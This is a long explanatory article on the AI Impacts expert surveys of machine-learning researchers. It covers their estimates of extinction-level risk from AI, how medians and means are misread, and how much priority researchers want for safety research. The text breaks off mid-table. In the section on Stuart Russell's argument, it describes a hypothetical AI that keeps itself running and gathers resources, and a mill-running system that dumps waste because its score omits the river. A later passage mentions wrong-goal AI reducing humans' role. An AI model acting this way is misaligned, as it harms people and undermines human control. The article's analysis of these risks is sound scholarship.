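# What AI Researchers Say About Extinction Risk and the Priority of Safety Research

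## The surveys, the people asked, and why their moral views matter

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of questionnaires about the future of artificial intelligence, emailed to people who publish research in the field. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run it with academic collaborators in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Researchers estimate when machines will be able to do various jobs, say whether they expect advanced AI to turn out well or badly for humanity, and judge how much priority society should give to making it safe. In each of the first three rounds, the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was about 5 percent. By 2023, a large majority wanted safety research to have more priority.

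People cite these results mostly in debates about AI policy. The results are also relevant to a dispute in moral philosophy about whose interests make preventing extinction urgent.

### Longtermism and the dispute about extinction

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists' distinctive reason to worry about extinction is that it would prevent every later generation from existing. If humanity died out this century, about eight billion people would die, but the people who would never be born could far outnumber them. Anyone who gives those future lives full weight will see their absence as by far the larger loss, and will place great value on even a very small reduction in the risk.

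Some people infer that extinction risk outranks causes such as poverty and disease only if future generations carry great moral weight. Without that weight, they argue, money does more good helping people who are sick or hungry now. Others hold that the danger to living people is enough to justify the priority. Even someone who cares only about their contemporaries has strong reason to avoid a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion of them, as long as it is likely enough and near enough, and something can be done about it.

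Much of this disagreement depends on facts rather than values. If the chance of extinction were one in a billion, the argument would depend almost entirely on concern for future generations, but if it were one in twenty, concern for people alive today might be enough. It therefore helps to know what informed people think the chance is, especially if they aren't already longtermists.

The most vocal advocates of reducing extinction risk provide poor evidence about whether people prioritize AI safety for reasons other than longtermism. Many of them are longtermists, and when one of them says that AI safety deserves priority, a listener cannot tell whether the size of the risk or the moral view is responsible. Authors at machine-learning conferences provide better evidence because they were selected for writing papers that reviewers accepted, not for their opinions about future generations.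 If a large group of them wants society to do more about AI risk, then either longtermism is much more common among engineers than one would guess, or people have other reasons for that priority.

The surveys are an indirect test because the organizers chose respondents without regard to their values but did not measure those values. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) lists the topics of the first survey: the timing of AI milestones, the possibility of runaway progress, the effect of advanced AI on human welfare, the drivers of AI research, sources of disagreement, safety research, and demographics. Moral philosophy is not on the list, so the number of longtermists among the respondents is unknown. A respondent might also favor safety research for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as concern about unfair hiring software.

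### Who received the survey

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences. The first ESPAI went to people who had published in 2015 at either of two leading conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The respondents came from 43 countries. Most worked in universities, and about a fifth worked in industry.

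The 2022 round used the same two conferences but went to only half of their authors. Another research team wanted to survey the same people that year, so the two teams split the authors at random. The half that received ESPAI should therefore resemble the half that did not.

For 2023 the organizers added authors from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), two conferences that cover a broader range of AI (AAAI and IJCAI), and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. This could have distorted comparisons with earlier years if authors at the new venues thought differently. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 rounds, shows that the 58 percent of participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

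| Round | Authors invited | Contacted | Responded | Answered the question on safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to June 2016 | NIPS and ICML, 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 167 |
| June to August 2022 | Random half of NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 | about 4,271 | 738 | 263 |
| October 2023 | Six venues, 2022 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 1,329 |

Between about one in seven and one in five of those contacted took part, depending on the year. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot to raise that share, in which the organizers offered payment to 1,003 authors and not to another 1,003. The first group responded at a substantially higher rate, and the organizers then offered everyone $50, as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity. The questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes. The payment gives some reason to answer to people with no special interest in the future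 of AI, whom a survey on this subject most easily misses.

### How the questionnaire works

Most respondents saw only a minority of the questions, chosen at random, because the organizers wanted to cover many topics in a short time. In 2023, nearly everyone received a question about the long-run effect of advanced AI, which drew 2,704 answers. About half received the question on safety research. The smaller counts in the last column of the table are therefore smaller because fewer people were asked, not because respondents avoided the subject.

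A small group chosen at random is still representative of the larger one, but its results are less precise. With 167 answers, a share near one half has a sampling margin of roughly 8 percentage points either way. With 1,329 answers, the margin falls below 3 points. So a difference of two or three points between the 2022 and 2023 rounds means very little, while a difference of twenty points since 2016 is hard to attribute to sampling chance.

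The organizers also used random assignment to test their own wording. On several topics, they wrote more than one version of a question and gave each to a different group. Since the groups differ only by chance, a large gap between their answers suggests that the wording caused it.

The surveyors changed the questions as little as they could between rounds. Almost all the 2023 questions repeat those of 2016 and 2022. The exceptions include a version of the extinction question limited to the next hundred years, and a set of new questions about the traits of future AI systems and the scenarios that deserve concern. A different team surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019 and altered many of the questions, including the definition of advanced AI, so AI Impacts considers much of that team's data not directly comparable with ESPAI. Each ESPAI round draws on a new set of authors, with some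 overlap, so a change between rounds shows that opinion in the field has moved but not how many individuals changed their minds.

### High-level machine intelligence

Several questions concern what the organizers call high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a hypothetical stage when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." The organizers asked respondents to set aside tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people have adopted.

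This is a demanding standard, because "every task" includes surgery, mathematical research and folding laundry. A machine that did all of them superbly but cost ten times a human worker's wage would not qualify. In an earlier survey, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom required only that a machine carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

The definition matters for reading the answers about extinction, because respondents to the question on long-run effects had to assume that HLMI will eventually exist. A researcher who thinks it is three centuries away can still say that it carries a 5 percent chance of disaster. That delay makes little difference to longtermists, but it is decisive for someone concerned only with people now alive, since a catastrophe in 2300 would kill none of them. The combined forecast in 2023 gave HLMI an even chance of being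 feasible by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 forecast, and most people now living can expect to see that year. However, the 2047 date is uncertain, because a differently worded question produced a much later one.

### Median and mean

Results from ESPAI are usually given as a median, sometimes with a mean, and the two can differ widely. Suppose five researchers estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 60 percent. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size, here 5 percent. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, here 76 divided by 5, or 15.2 percent.

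If the most worried researcher's estimate rises from 60 to 90 percent, the median stays at 5 percent but the mean rises to 21.2 percent, even though the other four estimates have not changed. The median is therefore a fair guide to the typical respondent, but it doesn't show how worried the most worried respondents are. The mean does reflect their estimates, but a few people can change it substantially.

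Neither figure implies agreement. In the example, only one person in five said 5 percent. A median of 5 percent means that at least half of the researchers answered 5 percent or more, and at least half answered 5 percent or less. It does not mean that one researcher in twenty expects extinction, or that half of them do.

### Who ran the surveys and who paid

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led every round. In 2016 her co-authors came from AI Impacts, Yale's political science department and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center that Bostrom directed. That center also supported the work, as did the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which later organized a well-known open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments. In 2022 and 2023 the team included researchers from the University of Bonn and Oxford's computer science department. Open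 Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded those rounds.

The respondents were not chosen for their moral views, but the organizers and funders belong largely to circles that take extinction risk seriously and where longtermism is common. A skeptic could reasonably ask whether this shaped the results. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace replies that funding for such work has been easy to find, so the organizers have little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias.

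That addresses the worry about money better than the worry about outlook. Organizers who already care about extinction need no financial incentive to ask about it, and their choice of topics may lead respondents to give it more thought than they otherwise would. The team's procedures are a better safeguard. It preregistered its plans for the 2023 survey and analysis, kept most questions the same between rounds, and posted the full questionnaire with anonymized answers, so critics can check for slanted questions or calculations chosen to favor a result.

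### The age of the answers

The peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the 2016 survey in 2018 and the 2022 and 2023 results together in October 2025. Peer review gives some assurance about the sampling and analysis, but it cannot establish that the forecasts are accurate. Grace and colleagues warn against treating experts' predictions as a reliable guide to the truth.

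By the time of publication, the newer set of answers was two years old. Those respondents had seen ChatGPT, which OpenAI released less than a year before the survey, but no AI systems from 2025 or 2026. Such judgments can date quickly. In the 2016 survey, respondents estimated when machines would be able to do an AI researcher's job better and more cheaply than a person. In Grace and colleagues' breakdown by region, the median estimate ranged from 80 years among people who had studied in Europe to about 124 years among those who had studied in North America. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable systems, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories volunteered, and automating research is not quite the same as replacing every researcher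 at lower cost, but these differences seem too small to explain a gap of a century.

Attitudes may have shifted too. In the 2023 survey, 35 percent of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ, so the two figures do not establish a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that the 2023 answers reflect what researchers think today. AI Impacts has described the results of its 2024 round as coming soon, so the latest published answers in its series are from October 2023.

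## What probability of extinction researchers gave

In 2023 the organizers asked researchers four questions about the probability of AI catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. The median answer was 5 percent on three questions and 10 percent on the one about losing control of AI. The questions differed in their assumptions, the outcomes they covered and their time frames, so the figures aren't interchangeable.

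### The four questions

Nearly everyone received the long-run question. Respondents had to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and then assign probabilities totaling 100 percent to five kinds of effect on humanity. These were extremely good effects, such as a rapid increase in human flourishing; effects that were good on balance, roughly neutral or bad on balance; and extremely bad effects, such as human extinction.

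A researcher might think HLMI has a 50 percent chance of ever existing and, if it does exist, a 10 percent chance of turning out extremely badly. This researcher should answer 10 percent, even though those beliefs put the overall chance of an HLMI disaster at 5 percent.

"Extremely bad" is also a loose category, which might include a permanent worldwide dictatorship. To clarify what respondents had in mind, the organizers added questions in 2022 about a narrower outcome: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." For short, this is an extinction-level outcome. The questions about it do not tell respondents to assume HLMI, and they come in three versions:

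- The general question is how likely "future AI advances" are to cause an extinction-level outcome.
- The control question is how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" is to cause one.
- The hundred-year question, new in 2023, is the general question limited to the next hundred years.

Each respondent got one of these versions at random, and in 2023 about twice as many people got the general question as either of the others. AI Impacts points out that everyone who completed the survey therefore got two questions about outcomes this severe: the long-run question and one of the three versions.

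### Extinction and disempowerment

Extinction means that every human dies, whereas disempowerment leaves people alive but permanently unable to influence what happens to them. Chimpanzees are in roughly this position today, because whether they have forests to live in depends on human decisions they have no say in.

The wording excludes some bad futures and is unclear about others. It excludes a century of machine rule that people eventually overthrow, because that would not be permanent. If a dictator used AI to rule everyone else forever, almost all people would be disempowered, but a human would still be in charge, so respondents could reasonably disagree about whether the species had lost its power. They could also disagree about a future in which people willingly leave every important decision to AI systems that serve them well.

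No ESPAI question covers extinction alone. A respondent who answered 10 percent may have put all 10 percent on AI killing everyone, or 2 percent on that and 8 percent on people surviving under machine control. The answer is therefore only an upper limit on the respondent's estimated probability of extinction, which could be far lower.

Writers often drop the second half of the definition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, reports the mean answer to the hundred-year question, 14.4 percent, as "extinction risk."

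Many longtermists would consider the distinction between extinction and disempowerment fairly unimportant, because humanity loses control of its future either way. It matters more to someone concerned only with people now alive. Near-term extinction would kill all eight billion of them, but they might all survive disempowerment, though in conditions few would choose.

### The answers in 2023

| Question | Number of answers | Median | Share answering 10 percent or more |
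|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run (extremely bad outcome) | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Hundred-year | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues describe the shares in the last column inconsistently. In their abstract, they write that these respondents gave "at least" a 10 percent chance, but in their discussion of the three extinction-level questions, they write "greater than" 10 percent. The difference could be large, because people often choose round numbers like 10 percent.

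The median answer to the control question was 10 percent. If 51 percent of those respondents had given more than 10 percent, the median would have been higher, so the 51 percent must include people who answered exactly 10 percent. The correct wording is therefore that 51 percent gave "at least" 10 percent.

The means are much higher than the medians. The mean was 9 percent on the long-run question and, as already mentioned, 14.4 percent on the hundred-year question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2 percent on the general question.

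The gap between the mean of 16.2 percent and the median of 5 percent implies that respondents were deeply divided. At least half of those who answered the general question gave 5 percent or less, and 47 percent gave 10 percent or more, so at most about 3 percent gave anything in between. For the mean to reach 16.2 percent, those who gave 10 percent or more must have averaged at least 28 percent, even if everyone in the lower half gave exactly 5 percent. The median therefore lies close to the border between a group that considers an extinction-level outcome unlikely or very unlikely and an almost equally large group that, on average, puts the chance at more than one in four.

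These numbers are still lower than those from people who seek out the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean answer of 50.5 percent to an adapted version of the general question, which the audience of an event at Harvard answered before the event began. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection, and also to changes in the question and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

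#### When researchers expect the danger

The general and hundred-year questions together give a rough idea of timing. The general question covers all time, including the next hundred years, so a consistent answer to it can't be lower than the answer to the hundred-year question. AI Impacts therefore argues that if researchers' median is 5 percent for the next hundred years, their median for all time must be at least 5 percent.

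The groups that received the two questions differed only by chance, so the mean of 14.4 percent for the next century can reasonably be compared with the mean of 16.2 percent for no time limit. Researchers collectively placed almost nine-tenths of the risk within the next century. Sampling error makes that fraction approximate, but only a large error would move most of the risk beyond the century. Many people now alive will die before the century ends, and respondents were not asked how they would spread the risk across it, so the means don't show how much of the risk falls within current lifetimes.

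#### Whether "extremely bad" meant extinction

Grace and colleagues note that answers to the long-run question were close to answers about extinction-level outcomes. They suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined involved extinction or disempowerment.

The medians fit this suggestion better than the means do. The mean was 9 percent on the long-run question and 16.2 percent on the general question. One would expect the long-run figure to be higher, because "extremely bad" appears to be the broader category and respondents could take the existence of HLMI for granted. One possible reason is that AI might cause a catastrophe before it reaches the level of HLMI, for instance by helping someone make an engineered virus. People also probably give a disaster a lower number when they must divide 100 percent among five outcomes than when they consider it alone.

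### Optimists who see a serious risk

In 2023, 68 percent of respondents to the long-run question thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of those who did, 48 percent still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

A researcher can be optimistic about AI and still think it could cause extinction. For example, one might assign 35 percent to extremely good outcomes, 35 to on balance good, 15 to neutral, 10 to on balance bad and 5 to extremely bad. This researcher is an optimist, with 70 percent on good outcomes and 15 percent on bad ones, but still sees a one in twenty chance of something like human extinction. People often think about surgery this way, expecting an operation to go well but still wanting to know the risk of death.

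About a third of all respondents (48 percent of 68 percent) were optimists of this kind. Since 58 percent of all respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, more than half of those who saw a risk that large were optimists on balance.

Among respondents to the AI Impacts survey who thought bad outcomes were more likely than good ones, 59 percent gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Of all respondents, 64 percent gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

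Some people hold confident opinions, particularly those who speak publicly on the subject. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists individual estimates, including 99.9 percent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and less than 0.01 percent from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. The people listed do not all mean the same thing by "doom," and they did not answer a common questionnaire, but the gap is far too wide for definitions to explain.

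ESPAI respondents also disagreed with one another, though less sharply. VentureBeat quotes the researchers' finding that one in ten participants gave at least a 25 percent chance to outcomes in the range of human extinction. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

The organizers asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI stem from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55 percent answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent." The question covered risks of every kind and did not specify whose concerns, so the answers cannot show what respondents think of arguments about extinction in particular. But they suggest that many researchers gave substantial probabilities to disaster without much sympathy for public alarm about AI.

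### Why the control question had a higher median

The control question covers only catastrophes that result from losing control of AI, while the general question also covers other catastrophes AI could cause. For example, a terrorist group might use an obedient AI system to design a virus. In a separate question, 73 percent of respondents thought that AI helping dangerous groups make such powerful tools deserved substantial or extreme concern. Because the control question covers fewer possibilities, nobody can consistently give it a higher probability than the general question. Yet the median answer was 10 percent to the control question and 5 percent to the general question.

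Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily gave inconsistent answers. The group that received the control question could by chance have included more people who were already worried about AI.

The medians also exaggerate the difference between the groups. Hardly anyone who received the general question answered 6, 7, 8 or 9 percent, so a median that rises above 5 percent is likely to jump straight to 10. An answer of 10 percent or more came from 47 percent of respondents to the general question and 51 percent of respondents to the control question, so the medians were 5 and 10 percent. If about one in thirty respondents to the general question had answered 10 percent instead of 5, the medians would have been the same.

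Chance would produce a gap of four percentage points between groups of these sizes a little less than one time in ten, so it could explain the whole difference, though not especially convincingly. The medians in 2022 were also 5 percent on the general question and 10 percent on the control question, with only 149 and 162 answers. Groups that small are weak evidence by themselves, but the same order in both years makes chance a less likely explanation.

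The wording probably contributed. Psychologists have found that a specific story can seem more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people thought a fictional woman named Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The question about "human inability to control" AI gives respondents a specific cause to imagine, which the question about "future AI advances" does not.

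These results suggest that the typical answer to either question is somewhere from 5 to 10 percent, and that small chance differences in sampling or wording can determine whether the median is 5 or 10. They don't show that researchers think losing control of AI is more dangerous than AI as a whole.

### Changes between rounds

Only the long-run question goes back to 2016. In that round, Grace and colleagues reported median probabilities of 20 percent for extremely good outcomes, 25 percent for on balance good, 20 percent for neutral, 10 percent for on balance bad and 5 percent for extremely bad. These total 80 percent rather than 100 because each median can come from a different person.

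The median probability researchers gave to extremely good outcomes had fallen to 10 percent by 2022 and was the same in 2023. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5 percent in all three rounds.

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome did not change between 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent.

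The 2022 figures are based on 559 answers, which gives that share a sampling margin of about 4 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain a ten-point fall. The conferences added in 2023 don't seem to explain it either, since researchers who had published at the original two gave answers similar to everyone else's. Differences in who finished the questionnaire may have contributed. Only 73 percent of respondents finished it in 2022, compared with 95 percent in 2023. If people worried about AI were more likely to finish, the 2022 figures would have been somewhat too high. Otherwise, the simplest explanation is that the field became less worried about the worst outcomes.

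Between the two surveys, ChatGPT and two widely publicized letters about the dangers of AI came out, and researchers' combined forecast for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier. Yet respondents in 2023 gave less weight than those in the earlier survey to the possibility that HLMI would end in disaster. Whatever caused the change, it is hard to argue that researchers were simply echoing the growing public alarm.

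AI Impacts has now published the results of its 2024 round as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought," suggests that expected dates for advanced AI moved closer again and that safety remained a concern. The short description published with it gives no probability for extremely bad or extinction-level outcomes. The median was 5 percent in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, but the subtitle and description don't show whether it stayed there in 2024.

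### How people misread the 5 percent figure

The 2023 results received wide coverage when Grace and colleagues released them in January 2024. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described the headlines as variations on the claim that researchers think there is a 5 percent chance AI could wipe out humanity. That claim does not fairly describe the outcome or the range of opinion. Respondents gave one probability covering extinction and other outcomes, and nearly half of those asked the general question put it at 10 percent or higher.

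Some reports introduced further errors. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* said the survey found a 5 percent chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity." Respondents asked about losing control gave a median of 10 percent, and their answers also covered futures in which humanity survives. IFLScience called 5 percent the mean prediction, but it was the median. The mean on the general question was more than three times as high.

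The median of 5 percent is the middle of the probabilities researchers gave, not the share of researchers who expected extinction. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance expects it not to happen.

Researchers who expect a catastrophe are those who gave it a probability above 50 percent. One in ten put at least 25 percent on extinction or similarly bad outcomes, so at most about a tenth expected a catastrophe on that measure. Even those researchers may have expected people to lose power but survive.

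## How much more safety research they wanted

Few of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. But 70 percent thought society should give AI safety research more priority, and only 8 percent thought it should have less. These views are consistent, since people can want more done to prevent a disaster they think is unlikely. It is much harder to tell from the researchers' answers how large an increase they wanted or what they would have given up for it.

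### What counted as safety research

The organizers first told respondents to count as safety research any AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at making the systems more capable. Under this definition, improving a driverless car's vision mainly to make it drive better isn't safety research, even though the car will hit fewer pedestrians as a result.

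As AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) shows, the definition came with four examples:

- making machine-learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, for the sake of safety and robustness rather than capabilities
- research on long-term existential risks from AI, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future
- formal verification for AI, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated specification
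- policy research on getting the greatest public benefit from AI

The organizers then asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized." The five answer options ran from "much less" to "much more," with "about the same" in the middle.

Only one of the four examples concerns existential risk. Policy research on public benefits hardly fits the definition, since its purpose is to get more good out of AI rather than to prevent harm. A researcher could answer "much more" because they worry about medical software that no doctor can understand, even if they never think about extinction.

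### The answers in three rounds

| Round | Answers | Much less | Less | About the same | More | Much more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 5% | 8% | 38% | 35% | 14% |
| 2022 | 263 | 2% | 9% | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 2% | 6% | 22% | 36% | 34% |

The share who answered "more" or "much more" rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023. Other published figures differ slightly. For 2016, Grace and colleagues originally gave 48 percent in their text and 47 percent in a table, but two percentage points of that year's group is only about three people. For 2022, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives 69 percent.

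Nearly all the growth was in "much more," while "more" stayed at about 35 percent. This pattern could have come from many researchers moving up just one step, with as many people entering the "more" column as leaving it. The median answer was just inside "about the same" in 2016 and was "more" in both later rounds.

The rise came before the public alarm of 2023. The share had reached 68 percent when the 2022 ESPAI round closed, more than three months before ChatGPT came out, and it hardly changed in 2023. The rise may have come much earlier, because *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports the same 68 percent from a 2019 poll, though that poll may have defined safety differently.

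Respondents were comparing the amount of safety research they wanted with the amount that existed at the time, so the same answer meant something different in each round. The share who answered "more" rose by 21 points between 2016 and 2023, even though the field had become far larger. If researchers had wanted a fixed amount of safety research, that growth would have satisfied some of them and the share would have fallen. Perhaps the amount they wanted grew faster than the field did, or perhaps they were thinking of safety's share of all AI research, which may not have grown much because work on capabilities was also expanding quickly.

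#### Adding bias to the examples

None of the four original examples mentions bias, such as hiring software rating women lower. In 2023 the organizers gave half the respondents a fifth example, research on finding, measuring and reducing biases in AI models. If many researchers cared about bias but hadn't thought of it as a safety topic, the new example should have raised support for more safety research.

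The example made no detectable difference. Grace and colleagues found that the two groups' average answers differed by 0.03 standard deviations, or about three hundredths of a step on the five-step scale. If the example had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time (p = 0.564). With roughly 660 people in each group, the test could easily miss a tiny effect, but it would very probably have detected one of a fifth of a step.

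The organizers therefore combined the groups, and the new example can't have produced the 70 percent. But the test doesn't show that respondents had extinction in mind. The definition already covered "potential risks of AI systems" of every kind, and many people may have counted bias among them without a reminder.

### What "more" leaves open

Two people can both answer "more" while disagreeing about how important AI safety is. Suppose society spends $100 million a year on AI safety research. Maria ranks AI safety below malaria, climate change and a dozen other causes, but she would still raise spending to $110 million. David thinks AI safety matters more than any other cause, but he believes few people can do useful work on it yet, so he would raise spending to $130 million now and wait for more researchers to finish their training.

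An answer of "much more" doesn't show that someone considers AI safety the most important cause either. They might want to raise the $100 million to $1 billion, a far larger increase than David wants, but think that $1 billion is plenty and that the next $100 billion should go to hospitals. A person who does consider AI safety the most important cause might even answer "about the same" if they thought the field already had all the money it could use well.

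The organizers didn't tell respondents how much safety research there was, and some probably had only a vague idea. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many of 111 AI experts were unfamiliar with specific safety concepts, although 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Two people who want the same amount of safety research will give different answers if one overestimates how much already exists.

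Respondents also didn't have to say who should pay for more safety research, or what society should do less of. Polls about public spending often have the same problem. When asked about one item at a time, people tend to want more money for schools, hospitals and roads, and some of the same people want lower taxes. Machine-learning researchers might even benefit from more safety research, because interpretability is a common topic at the conferences where they publish and some of the new money could go to them. Others may have feared that the money would come out of their own budgets. The answers don't show how much either consideration mattered.

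"Society" is also vague, and could mean governments, universities, charities or the companies that sell AI. People who want carmakers to do more crash tests usually mean that carmakers owe this to their customers, not that crash tests matter more than famine relief. A researcher could want AI companies to test their products more thoroughly for the same reason. The dispute about longtermism is about which causes should come first, and no ESPAI question compares AI safety with malaria, poverty or nuclear war.

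*Expert Survey* (2025) comes closer to a ranking. It reports how specialists rated 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security for importance and for tractability, which is roughly how much progress extra work would bring. Each area's score is the product of its two ratings, so an important area where nobody knows how to make progress can end up below a less important one. But all 105 areas are kinds of safety and security research, so the ranking can't show how safety compares with anything else.

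The ESPAI answers refute the claim that real AI researchers don't believe in safety research. In 2017 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that anyone who said this was now "just empirically wrong." He based this on the 47 percent figure and guessed that the next survey might pass 50 percent, which it did easily.

### Russell's alignment problem

ESPAI comes closest to a ranking in three questions about an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Respondents first read a 2014 passage in which Russell raises concerns about machines that are very good at making decisions, whether or not they are conscious. The machine he describes chooses its actions using a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes. Russell argues that this formula may leave out things people care about, because human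 values are very difficult to pin down. He adds that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task.

An AI system can do a lot of damage if the formula for its score is incomplete. Suppose a system runs a steel mill and controls the mill's output, its spending and the amount of waste it pours into the river. The system's score depends on steel and spending but not on waste. If dumping a ton of waste is even one dollar cheaper than treating it, the plan with the highest score is to dump all of it. The system does this because the formula leaves out the river, not because it is hostile to the river. Russell makes the mathematical point that when a score depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often set the others to extreme values. As he puts it, "you get exactly what you ask for,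 not what you want." Researchers call the task of making an AI system's goals match what people want the alignment problem.

The organizers then asked whether the argument points at an important problem. They also asked how valuable it is to work on that problem today, and how hard the problem is, compared with other problems in AI. The table combines neighboring answers.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
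|---|---|---|---|
| Very important, or among the most important in the field | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| More valuable to work on today than other AI problems | 8% | 27% | 31% |
| As valuable | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| Less valuable | 63% | 40% | 30% |
| Harder than other AI problems | 33% | 57% | 57% |

In 2023, 41 percent of respondents called the problem very important, and another 13 percent put it among the most important in the field. But only 31 percent considered it more valuable to work on today than other AI problems, while 30 percent considered it less valuable.

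These answers are compatible. A scientist choosing a project has to consider how much a year of work is likely to achieve, and 57 percent of respondents thought this problem was harder than others. They could also think that many other problems in AI were very important, and some may have thought it was too early to work on a danger from machines that didn't yet exist.

Alexander suggested this last explanation for the 2016 answers, after wondering why so few researchers gave high priority to a danger that most of them accepted as real. If it were the main reason, researchers should have valued the problem more as advanced AI came to seem closer. They did, but the timing fits only loosely. The share who considered the problem more valuable than others grew by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, while the forecast date for HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060. The share grew by just 4 points in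 the following year, when the date moved to 2047. Still, with the passage of time, HLMI was several years nearer in 2022 than it had been in 2016, so the explanation may be partly right.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) describes "broad support" among researchers for both the premises and the conclusions of AI safety arguments. The premises did have broad support, since 70 percent thought Russell's problem was at least moderately important. But the description overstates support for the conclusions, if those include the claim that people should work on the problem now, because 63 percent considered it less valuable to work on than other problems. The description fits the 2023 results better, when 70 percent considered it at least as valuable.

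The 39 percent who answered "as valuable" weren't necessarily satisfied with the current amount of safety research. If alignment is as valuable to work on as computer vision but has a hundredth as many researchers, someone could reasonably want many more people to move into it. However, all three questions compare Russell's problem only with other problems in AI. A researcher who considered it the most valuable of those might still give to malaria charities first.

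### Which dangers concerned them most

In 2023 the organizers also asked 1,345 researchers how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years, on a scale from "no concern" to "extreme concern." AI making it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, and 86 percent of those who answered thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The manipulation of public opinion followed at 79 percent. Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations and dangerous groups using it to make powerful tools each drew 73 percent, and worsening economic inequality drew 71 percent.

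Two of the eleven scenarios involved AI systems with the wrong goals. Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by how many people chose "extreme concern." A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals are not set right came seventh, just behind biased AI making unjust situations worse. AI systems with the wrong goals becoming very powerful and reducing the role of humans in making decisions came tenth. Only people struggling to find meaning in their lives once machines did nearly all the work ranked lower.

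Grace and colleagues don't give exact percentages for the two wrong-goals scenarios, but they report that more than 30 percent of respondents thought each of the eleven scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern, and that more than half thought this about six of them. Five of those six are the scenarios with percentages above, so at least one of the wrong-goals scenarios must have fallen between 30 and 50 percent.

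Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario might seem concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, so the ratings don't show that researchers considered deepfakes worse than a catastrophe caused by AI. Deepfakes already existed in 2023, whereas a respondent might have thought a catastrophe from misaligned AI quite improbable, or likely only after the thirty-year period. The order also comes from adding up separate ratings, and a respondent could choose "extreme concern" for all eleven scenarios.

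Still, misaligned AI probably wasn't the main reason most researchers wanted more safety research, since it ranked seventh among the scenarios. The definition of safety research covered work on every scenario on the list that counts as a risk of AI systems, so someone worried only about propaganda and surveillance also had reason to answer "more." The totals can't show how much fear of extinction contributed, because they don't link each person's answer about priority to their other answers.

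### Whether they wanted AI to slow down

Another new question in 2023 concerned speed. The organizers asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. AI Impacts lists the 675 answers:

| Preferred pace | Share |
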